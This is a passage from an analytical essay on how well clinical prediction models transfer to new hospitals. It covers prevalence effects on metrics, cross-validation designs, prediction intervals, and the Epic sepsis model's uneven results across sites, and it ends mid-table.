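In simulations with 200 patients per centre, this method reduced the typical error from 0.047 to 0.028. But it overestimated performance at the weakest centre, giving an average estimate of about 0.71 when the true value was 0.66, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for sites where a model fails.

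### Metrics that change with prevalence

Some metrics change when a disease is more or less common, even if the model separates sick and healthy patients equally well. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% at every hospital. If the share of patients with the disease is p, then

accuracy = 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p)

positive predictive value = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

The positive predictive value, which machine learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. F1 combines it with sensitivity.

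| Prevalence | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.5% | 19% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 82% | 53% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 85% | 82% | 0.86 |

Accuracy barely changes between hospitals, but a positive result is much less reliable at the first, where four out of five alarms are false. Telling every patient there that they are healthy would give an accuracy of 95%. The variation in positive predictive value and F1 would count towards τ² even though the test works the same everywhere. That variation would still matter to the hospitals, because staff have to deal with the false alarms.

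In the comparison of police stops, precision also depends on how often the people stopped in each group had weapons, so a difference in precision is not by itself evidence that the model ranks people in one group less accurately.

### Why calibration can vary when discrimination does not

A change in disease prevalence can alter a model's calibration without changing its sensitivity, specificity or C statistic. Those three measures depend on how test results are distributed among people with and without the disease, while calibration depends on how common the disease is among people with a given test result.

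By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a risk of 50% at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. For a patient with identical results at a hospital where 5% have it, the correct risk is 17%. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the C statistic stay the same, but the unadjusted model will greatly overestimate risk at the second hospital.

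van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses causality to predict which property will hold. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses. If only the frequency of the disease changes between sites, discrimination should be stable and calibration should not. In prognosis, present characteristics such as age and cholesterol lead to a later outcome. If only the mix of those characteristics changes, a well-calibrated model should stay calibrated, but its C statistic will usually change, as in hospitals E and F.

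He tested part of this theory on 1,170 validations of cardiovascular models. As predicted, changes in the C statistic varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and he could not test calibration with these data.

The rule has exceptions. The leg-clot model is diagnostic, but its C statistic ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a prognostic model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy, which should have stayed calibrated under the rule. Its AUROC was 0.708 in development and 0.718 among 100 patients elsewhere, but those patients' odds of inflammation were about a third of those predicted. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that many diagnostic models include causes such as age, and that factors missing from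 a model can differ between sites.

His framework also implies that if discrimination and calibration are both stable across the tested sites, the sites may have been too similar to be a demanding test. A small τ for both measures would then be weak evidence of how the model would perform at a different kind of hospital.

None of the official WILDS scores measures calibration. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that gives every flagged patient a risk of 95% gets the same accuracy as one that gives them all 70%, although a doctor might operate on the first figure and order another test on the second. Accuracy does fall when miscalibration pushes cases across the cut-off, but it is unclear from accuracy alone whether the model still ranks cases well and needs only a new cut-off, or has lost the ability to tell them apart. Benchmarks could distinguish these two problems by reporting AUROC and a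 calibration measure for each site.

### Does the cause matter?

When a model misses a patient's cancer, it makes no difference to the patient whether the model transferred badly or the hospital's scans are unusually hard to read. The definition of a deployment failure also ignores the cause. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should therefore look at the score the model is likely to get there, and a prediction interval for that score should include variation in difficulty. Subtracting the difficulty would make Terraref_2 look better than KSU_3, but a breeder at Terraref_2 would still be using a model that is 16% accurate.

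The right fix depends on the cause. More local training data would help at KSU_3 and probably in SAP, but it did not help with the police stops. If the available information is too weak, a site needs better measurements or should not use the model. If only the overall level of risk is wrong, Debray and colleagues recommend changing the model's intercept, which takes far less data than retraining. They advise re-estimating individual coefficients or adding predictors only when the predictors work differently at the new site.

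Even a simple correction can go wrong if nobody asks why it is needed. The Framingham heart disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and researchers adjusted it to each group's averages. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises their studies for not discussing why the model overestimated risk.

Suppose a hospital's records miss a third of heart attacks. A model that predicts risk correctly would then appear to predict 50% too many heart attacks. Recalibrating it to those records would cut its predicted risks by a third, and doctors would underestimate their patients' risk. The hospital should correct its records instead of recalibrating the model.

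## Which summary has best predicted results at unseen sites?

A hospital can use results from other sites to predict how well a model will perform at the hospital, whether it will outperform a rival model, and how likely it is to fall below the hospital's minimum performance. A summary that helps with one of these predictions may be useless for another. Most studies that calculate a summary and then test it at new sites examine the first two predictions.

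### Predicting the level of performance

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating a model's AUROC at a new site. K-fold cross-validation mixes the patients from all sites and divides them at random into K parts. It then tests a model on each part after training it on the others, so each site appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-source-out cross-validation, like leave-one-hospital-out evaluation, holds out one whole source at a time for testing.

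The data were 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Some sources combine several hospitals, in one case 11. The models had to recognise 16 diagnoses and the heart's normal rhythm. The experiment had four steps:

1. Set aside one source to act as the new site.
2. Estimate the AUROC from the other four sources with each method, using K = 4 so that both methods train four models.
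3. Train a final model on all four sources and measure its AUROC at the source set aside.
4. Subtract the result from each estimate, and repeat for the other sources.

The table gives the errors for four kinds of classifier, with AUROC averaged over diagnoses. A positive mean error is an overestimate. The root mean square error (RMSE) combines the mean error and the standard deviation (SD).

| Classifier | K-fold: mean error | SD | RMSE | Leave-source-out: mean error | SD | RMSE |
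|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer neural network | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

K-fold estimates were too high for every classifier, while leave-source-out estimates were about right on average. Leinonen and colleagues also calculated an AUROC that pools the predictions for all diagnoses. By that measure, K-fold overestimated performance by 0.06 to 0.18, and leave-source-out had a mean error between −0.02 and 0.01. Leave-source-out had the lower RMSE in all eight comparisons, although its errors varied more in seven of them. These comparisons share the same five sources, so they are much weaker evidence than eight separate studies.

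The near-zero mean error is partly a result of the design. Each source acts as the new site once and is one of the sources used for the estimate in the other four rounds. The same five sources therefore supply both the estimates and the results. Apart from small differences in which diagnoses count, the mean error equals the average over sources of

(AUROC after training on three other sources) − (AUROC after training on all four others)

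It measures only the effect of training on one fewer source, which was about 0.03 for the transformer and almost nothing for the other classifiers. This is useful to know when there are few sites, but it is not evidence that a sixth source would resemble these five.

The standard deviation of the errors is more informative about a sixth source. If the choice of training sources makes little difference, each error is 5/4 times the gap between one source's AUROC and the mean of all five, so multiplying the standard deviation by 4/5 gives a rough estimate of τ. This estimate is about 0.02 for XGBoost and 0.11 for the residual network. Even an unbiased prediction of the residual network's AUROC at a new source could therefore easily be wrong by 0.1.

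K-fold estimates barely varied between folds, which would make them look precise as well as high. Leinonen and colleagues tested how much the sources differed by training a network to identify each ECG's source from the ECG, age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. A diagnostic model can learn patterns specific to each source, which raise its K-fold score but may not help elsewhere. Labelling practices differed too. One Chinese hospital did not explicitly record normal rhythm, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in that label for its abnormal ECGs. Such differences in labels may account for some of the apparent drop in performance at new sources.

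Developers with data from only one source cannot use leave-source-out cross-validation. Leinonen and colleagues simulated this situation by running 5-fold cross-validation within each of five sources and testing the resulting model on the other four. With four classifiers and two versions of AUROC, this gave 40 mean errors. In 39 of them, cross-validation overestimated the AUROC on the other sources, by at most 0.24.

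### Four intensive-care datasets

Results from intensive care also show large errors at individual sites. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis from 311,400 intensive-care stays in four datasets. The AUROC of models trained on one dataset fell by up to 0.21 on another. The table shows the AUROC on each dataset for models trained on the other three.

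| Dataset left out | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.742 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.746 |
| eICU (US, 208 hospitals) | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.711 |
| MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.787 |

If we predict each figure with the mean of the other three in its column, we come within 0.06 in ten of the 12 cases. The largest error is for kidney injury at HiRID, where the AUROC was 0.683 and the mean of the other three datasets was 0.832. A model trained on HiRID's own data reached about 0.83, so the patients there were not unusually hard to classify.

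The clinical 95% prediction interval from those three scores would run from 0.45 to above 1. It contains 0.683, but it would also contain the score of a nearly useless model. Replacing the t multiplier with 1.96 would give an interval of 0.77 to 0.89, which excludes 0.683.

A model's score at its training site can also accurately predict its score at a new site where another model would do better. The sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 at MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that the eICU model was a poor choice for MIMIC-IV, despite its apparently stable performance. They also found that models trained on several datasets often overestimated risk at the one left out, so an accurate forecast of AUROC does not ensure good calibration.

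If sites are exchangeable, the mean over sites is in theory the best single forecast, because no other fixed number has a lower expected squared error. Suppose true performance is normally distributed across sites with a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points, and chance errors are negligible. With five tested sites, the RMSE at a new site is 5.5 points for the site average and 8.4 points for the worst-domain score. With 20 sites, it is 5.1 points for the average and 10.9 for the worst score. The worst score tends to fall as more sites are tested, which makes it a worse forecast. The average becomes a better forecast, but its RMSE cannot drop below τ.

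### Does in-distribution accuracy predict the ranking?

It is possible to know which of several models will do best at a new site without knowing how well any of them will do there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that in-distribution accuracy often predicts this ranking very well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data.

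Before fitting a line, they transformed both accuracies with the probit function, which converts an accuracy to the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains.

| Change in the data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
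| CIFAR-10 (small photos), recreated test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| FMoW satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks pretrained on other photos | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

They explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes of data have centres at m and −m in d dimensions, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights w of length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(w·m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the new site, the centre m moves to αm + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

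probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + β(w·Δ)/(γσ)

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. The argument fails if the change is not random with respect to the models, for example if a new scanner alters the features they use.

The slope affects the level but not the ranking, as this example with two new sites shows.

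| Model | Familiar sites | New site with slope 0.7 | New site with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 75.8% | 61.8% |
| B | 93.3% | 85.3% | 67.4% |
| C | 97.7% | 91.9% | 72.6% |

Model C is the best choice at both new sites, but a hospital that needs 80% accuracy could use it only at the first. The slope at a new site is unknown until someone tests models there.

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) trained FMoW models with four combinations of training settings. The four ranked in the same order by worst-region accuracy on images from 2013 to 2015 as on images from 2016 onwards, but the best combination's accuracy in its worst region fell from 52.5% to 34.8%.

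A high R² is also less useful when the candidates are similar. Suppose R² is 0.98 across a wide range of models, and a hospital is choosing among good ones whose transformed accuracies have a standard deviation one tenth as large. If the scatter around the line stays the same, R² among these models is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.02), or about 0.33.

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, did not follow the pattern. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues still found large variation after averaging each model over ten training runs.

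### A larger test and two challenges

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the idea on 172 pairs of training and test datasets, using more than 31,000 networks. Some pairs showed a clear trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new data. In others, models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy had very different results on the new data, all the models did badly on it, or the two accuracies were unrelated.

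In-distribution error was still the best predictor among the measures available from a single dataset. Its rank correlation with error on new data averaged about 0.49, which is useful but far below the almost perfect fits in Miller and colleagues' table. Average error across other out-of-distribution datasets was a better predictor. This result is the closest published evidence for using a site average to rank models, but the researchers could not include Camelyon17, the only task involving hospitals, because they had just one out-of-distribution test set for it. They also did not test worst-domain scores, quantiles or intervals.

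Wenzel and colleagues found no dataset where higher in-distribution accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy elsewhere, and they recommend maximising in-distribution accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disagree in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies missed it.

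An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model that looks only at tissue is right for 80% of images at every hospital. The colour of the stain agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of images at the training hospitals but only 10% at a new one. If a model follows the colour for a share q of images, chosen at random, and the tissue for the rest, its accuracy is

- 80% + 10q points at the training hospitals
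- 80% − 70q points at the new hospital

Raising q from 0 to 0.2 increases in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 82% but cuts accuracy at the new hospital to 66%, so anyone choosing by in-distribution accuracy would pick the model that does worse at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. But in-distribution accuracy changed little on Camelyon17, and the clearest patterns came from classifiers that the researchers deliberately trained to rely on different features. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

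A positive correlation across all patients can also hide a negative one among many of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the fifth collection, the correlation was −0.60.

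These two figures can both be true because a correlation does not measure the size of a change. Suppose a better in-distribution model loses 1 point on 77% of the new images and gains 10 points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points, even though it does worse on most images. In the X-ray data, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

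Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset with an algorithm that searches for images with the lowest possible correlation. They used separate groups of models for the search and the final test, so the result is not just a fit to the noise of particular models. The trend stayed positive in random subsets of the same size. But no hospital would receive exactly these images. The result shows that the ranking could reverse at a site with many such patients, but not how often it does.

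*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), goes further, treating a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as a sign of an unsuitable benchmark. If a benchmark is meant to penalize reliance on unstable clues, such as a stain colour whose meaning changes between sites, then models that rely on them should do well in-distribution and badly elsewhere. By this argument, the strong correlations in many benchmarks partly reflect which changes their designers included. The criticism applies to tests of methods that try to avoid unstable clues. In-distribution accuracy can still be useful at a site where those clues work.

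### Choosing a model before it reaches a new site

Developers usually train many versions of a model and release one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among them. Validation data from the training sites are usually plentiful, but Teney and colleagues point out that using them to choose can discard the models that would do best at other sites. Data from other sites are more relevant, but a site used to choose the model is no longer unseen in the final test.

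One outside site is not enough to choose a training method, since the ranking of ordinary training reversed between Camelyon17's validation and test hospitals. Even dozens of sites may not be enough to decide between two close options. Irie and colleagues saved versions of an iWildCam model at regular points during training and compared two rules for choosing one. On the 32 validation cameras, the version chosen by accuracy was 66.6% accurate, and the version chosen by macro F1 was 64.1% accurate. On the 48 test cameras, their accuracies were 68.6% and 69.0%. They describe the link between validation and test results as weak, though this comparison covers only two versions from each of three training runs.

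Leinonen and colleagues suggest also using leave-source-out to choose settings, by running a second round within each round of testing. This keeps the test source out of every decision but requires many training runs. With five sources and 20 candidate settings, each test source requires 4 × 20 runs to choose a setting and one more to train the final model, or 405 runs across all five.

Developers also have to decide which summary of the validation results to maximise. On FMoW, Irie and colleagues compared picking model versions by total accuracy with picking them by accuracy in the worst region. Picking by the worst region raised worst-region accuracy in the later test years by 0.2 to 0.6 points and lowered total accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points. The gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points. The regions were also the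 same in both periods, so the comparison did not test the models on new places.

The intensive-care results allow a rough comparison of the average and the lowest score as predictors of performance on a new dataset. Rockenschaub and colleagues report AUROCs for six training methods on each of the four datasets, for all three tasks. For each task, we can leave out one dataset at a time, choose the method with the highest average AUROC or the highest minimum AUROC on the other three, and check its AUROC on the dataset left out. In six of the 12 cases, both rules choose the same method, or the method with the highest average ties with another for the highest minimum. The table shows the other six cases, where the rules disagree. VREx is a training method that penalises differences in risk between training sites.

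| Task and dataset left out | Chosen by average | Chosen by worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, AUMCdb | Group DRO: 0.856 | CORAL: 0.851 |
| Kidney injury, eICU | CORAL: 0.723 | VREx: 0.656 |
| Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV | Group DRO: 0.833 | CORAL: 0.822 |
| Sepsis, AUMCdb | ERM: 0.742 | Group DRO: 0.728 |
| Sepsis, HiRID | ERM: 0.746 | Group DRO: 0.734 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | ERM: 0.787 | Group DRO: 0.785 |

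Choosing by average score gave the better result all six times. With only three scores available, the worst-score rule depends on a single dataset, and HiRID's low scores for kidney injury determine the choice in two of the cases. The evidence is weak, however, because several differences are tiny and the models behind the other three scores had been trained on the dataset left out. Using ordinary training (ERM) in all 12 cases would have given an AUROC about 0.004 higher on average than choosing by average score, mainly because ERM reached 0.804 for kidney injury at eICU.

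### How often do prediction intervals hold?

A chance of failure calculated from the clinical prediction interval is only as accurate as the interval. Simulations can show whether a nominal 95% interval contains 95% of new sites.

When all sites are large and performance is normally distributed, we can calculate the coverage exactly. The correct multiplier then comes from a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so using the usual K − 2 makes the interval too wide. The resulting interval covers 99.4% of new sites with three tested sites, 96.7% with five and 95.3% with ten.

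Small sites cause the opposite problem. Suppose ten hospitals each test a model on about 50 patients, and the chance error in each hospital's accuracy is 5 points. If τ is 2.5 points, I² is 20%.

- In 38% of such studies, the observed scores vary no more than chance alone would predict, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The interval then reflects only the uncertainty in the mean and covers just 77% of new hospitals.
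- In the other 62%, the interval covers about 97%.
- Overall coverage is about 89%.

A hospital reading one of the studies in the first group would see a narrow interval and no sign of variation between sites. But the estimate of τ² would be low because there was too little data, and the interval does not account for that.

In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2017) found similar problems in a broader set of simulations. The conventional interval worked properly only when I² was above 30% and the studies were of similar size. When variation between studies was small and their sizes differed a lot, coverage was far too low, and adding more studies did not reliably correct it. Validation studies often include hospitals of very different sizes.

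These simulations draw new sites from the same distribution as the tested ones. Real sites may not follow that distribution, and few checks against them exist. Two small examples are the MIDOG tumour types, with three misses out of 12, and the wheat sessions, with two out of 21, but neither is precise enough to estimate coverage for medical models.

### A test that would compare the summaries

No published study seems to compare an average, a worst-domain score, a quantile and a prediction interval as forecasts for the same unseen sites. Evaluations of cross-validation measure errors in the predicted level of performance, accuracy-on-the-line studies examine model rankings, and interval simulations check coverage. Because these studies score different predictions, their results can't be combined to identify the best summary overall.

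A collection such as eICU, with 208 hospitals, would allow a direct comparison:

1. Train a range of models on some of the hospitals, then freeze them.
2. Draw 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the other hospitals at random as test sites, and calculate every summary from their results.
3. Use each summary to forecast each model's score, the ranking of the models, and the chance of a score below a limit fixed in advance.
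4. Compare the forecasts with results at the remaining hospitals, and repeat with new random draws.

The comparison needs a fair way to turn each summary into a forecast. An average alone gives no probability of failure, so the researchers could combine it with a typical τ from earlier models. A worst-domain score gives a 1/(K + 1) probability that a new site will score below it, but no probability for other limits. For a quantile method, a natural forecast is the share of tested sites below the limit. The mean combined with the estimated τ gives a probability from the t distribution. The same test could include forecasts made from a new hospital's own unlabelled data.

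The researchers could score the failure forecasts with the Brier score. A 10% forecast of failure scores 0.01 if the model meets the limit and 0.81 if it fails. For intervals, they should report the width as well as the coverage, since an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the AUROC. They should analyze small hospitals separately because those hospitals' results contain so much chance error.

Leaving out one site at a time would not be an adequate shortcut for testing the worst-domain score. If there are no ties, exactly one of K sites has the lowest score, so the share of sites that score below the minimum of the others is always 1/K. The size of the drop does vary, however. In the intensive-care results, the lowest dataset was 0.03 below the next lowest for death and sepsis, but 0.12 below it for kidney injury.

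Even 208 hospitals would give limited information about failures. If 100 hospitals remain for the final comparison and a model fails at ten of them, the 95% range for its true failure rate is roughly 5% to 18%. Repeating the random draws reuses the same hospitals. Testing more models at these hospitals adds less information than testing at new ones, because one unusual hospital may cause several models to fail.

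Drawing sites at random also makes them exchangeable, which favours the interval and the rank-based forecasts. A second version should hold out whole regions, types of hospital or later years. If the interval predicted failures best in the first version but not in the second, hospitals would have good reason to use it only when the tested sites resemble their own.

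## Would these summaries have warned of real failures?

Until someone runs such a comparison, the best evidence comes from documented cases in which a model had problems at new hospitals or clinics. For each case, we can calculate the summaries from the results available beforehand and check whether any of them indicated the problem.

### The Epic sepsis model before 2021

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which the company had built on records from three health systems. The model's documentation gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the AUROC, based on three sites, but no central estimate (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

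Hospitals could also read one evaluation from Colorado, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019). It reported an AUROC of 0.73 for 8,206 stays pooled across five hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The 0.73 equals the average of sensitivity and specificity at the single alert threshold they used, so the AUROC over all thresholds was probably higher. The paper also contained a warning about timing, which no AUROC could convey. Scores typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

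In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that each health system needs to set its own. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

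### Nine hospitals, nine results

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's AUROC by corresponding with the researchers.

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
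|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis (%) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The site average is 0.65 and the worst-domain score is 0.54, barely better than chance. The standard deviation is 0.07, and almost none of it is sampling error because every hospital had more than 33,000 encounters. The clinical formula gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.48 to 0.83.

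Later results allow a small test of that interval. When Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version of the model at four health systems, they also kept the first version running in the background. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so its highest result was just above the interval. The earlier nine-hospital average, 0.65, matched the lowest of the four new results. Differences in how the two studies defined sepsis may partly explain why the new results were higher.

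The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80. Without hospitals A and B, it is only −0.21, so the correlation depends largely on those two.

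It also fails to predict the Colorado result. Bennett and colleagues found a sepsis rate of 18% and reported an AUROC of 0.73, but a straight line through the nine hospitals would give about 0.45 at that rate. They counted cases by billing codes, so their 18% may not be comparable with the other rates.

### Could anyone have known from three sites?

Epic's published interval suggested an average AUROC of about 0.80, which gave no warning of a problem. The company's lowest site score would probably not have helped. Suppose all three of its sites scored above 0.72, the highest AUROC among the nine hospitals. If all 12 sites were exchangeable, Epic's three would have only a 1 in 220 chance of being the top three. The nine hospitals belong to one network, so they provide less evidence than nine independent ones, but Epic's sites do not look like a random draw from the same pool. A different definition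 of sepsis or a different way of scoring the model could produce the same gap.

A prediction interval would have been too wide to help. If the published interval came from three large sites with equal weights, τ was about 0.03. The prediction interval then runs from 0.34 to above 1, and the chance of an AUROC below 0.70 at a new site is 11%. Michigan's result falls within this interval, but almost any other result would too.

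Patel and colleagues also collected results for other Epic models. These results show whether such a forecast can be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. The deterioration index predicts which patients will need intensive care or die, and the end-of-life index predicts death over a longer period.

| Model | Epic's 95% interval | Epic's sites | Average in independent tests | Range in independent tests |
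|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.75 to 0.84 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Readmission | 0.73 to 0.74 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End of life | 0.89 to 0.90 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |

Before outside testing, the sepsis model and the deterioration index looked almost the same. The calculation above gave the sepsis model an 11% chance of an AUROC below 0.70 at a new site and the deterioration index a 14% chance. In independent tests, however, the sepsis model fell below 0.70 in eight of 11 results and the deterioration index in one of 15.

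The end-of-life index performed very consistently across Epic's sites. Its prediction interval would have been about 0.83 to 0.96, though this is a rough estimate because the published limits were rounded. All three independent results were lower. Two of them covered only cancer patients, so a different case mix may explain part of the drop.

In these examples, the spread across three sites the developer chose did not distinguish the model that held up from the others. I² would not have distinguished them afterwards either, because it was at least 93% for every Epic model that Patel and colleagues pooled, including the deterioration index.

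### Which predictions count?

The sepsis model's AUROC varied more with how it was calculated than with the hospital. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated it three ways for the same 77,582 stays at Michigan. The model updates its score throughout a stay, and they used each patient's highest score.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
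|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a warning is too late. The third row is closest to what a doctor needs, a warning about a patient nobody suspects yet. The model did slightly worse than chance in that row. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model could use some of those orders, such as antibiotics, as evidence of sepsis.

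The three AUROCs differ by 0.40 at one hospital, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the nine hospitals. A hospital that compares its AUROC with a developer's therefore needs to know which predictions each includes. If a score measures the wrong thing at every site, no summary across sites can correct for that.

### The second version

Epic's second version uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so only one was within Epic's range. Even if sites are exchangeable, a new one has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of three, so a range from three sites is a poor guide to the result at a new site.

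The average AUROC over the four systems, 0.87, predicted the next published result well. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, and found an AUROC of 0.89 with the same broad definition of sepsis. It was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural ones. Each system had trained or tuned the model locally, so these results show how well Epic's training procedure works across sites, but not how well a model trained elsewhere would perform at a given hospital.

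The definition of sepsis again mattered more than the type of hospital. With two other standard definitions, Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately.

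The second version outperformed the first at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

### X-rays that revealed the hospital

The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) never went into use, but their study shows how a pooled score can reward a model for something other than detecting pneumonia. They copied the design of an earlier network whose published results came from NIH images alone, so those results could not show how much its performance varied between sites (τ).

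The combined model's pooled AUROC of 0.931 was far above the 0.815 it reached in Indiana. The site average (0.77) and the worst-domain score (0.73) were closer, though both were slightly too low. The prediction interval used in clinical statistics cannot be calculated here, because with only two sites it has zero degrees of freedom.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

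To test whether models exploit this information, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied from set to set. The third column below shows the AUROC that hospital identity alone would give, calculated from the formula.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Pooled AUROC of the model | AUROC in Indiana |
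|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
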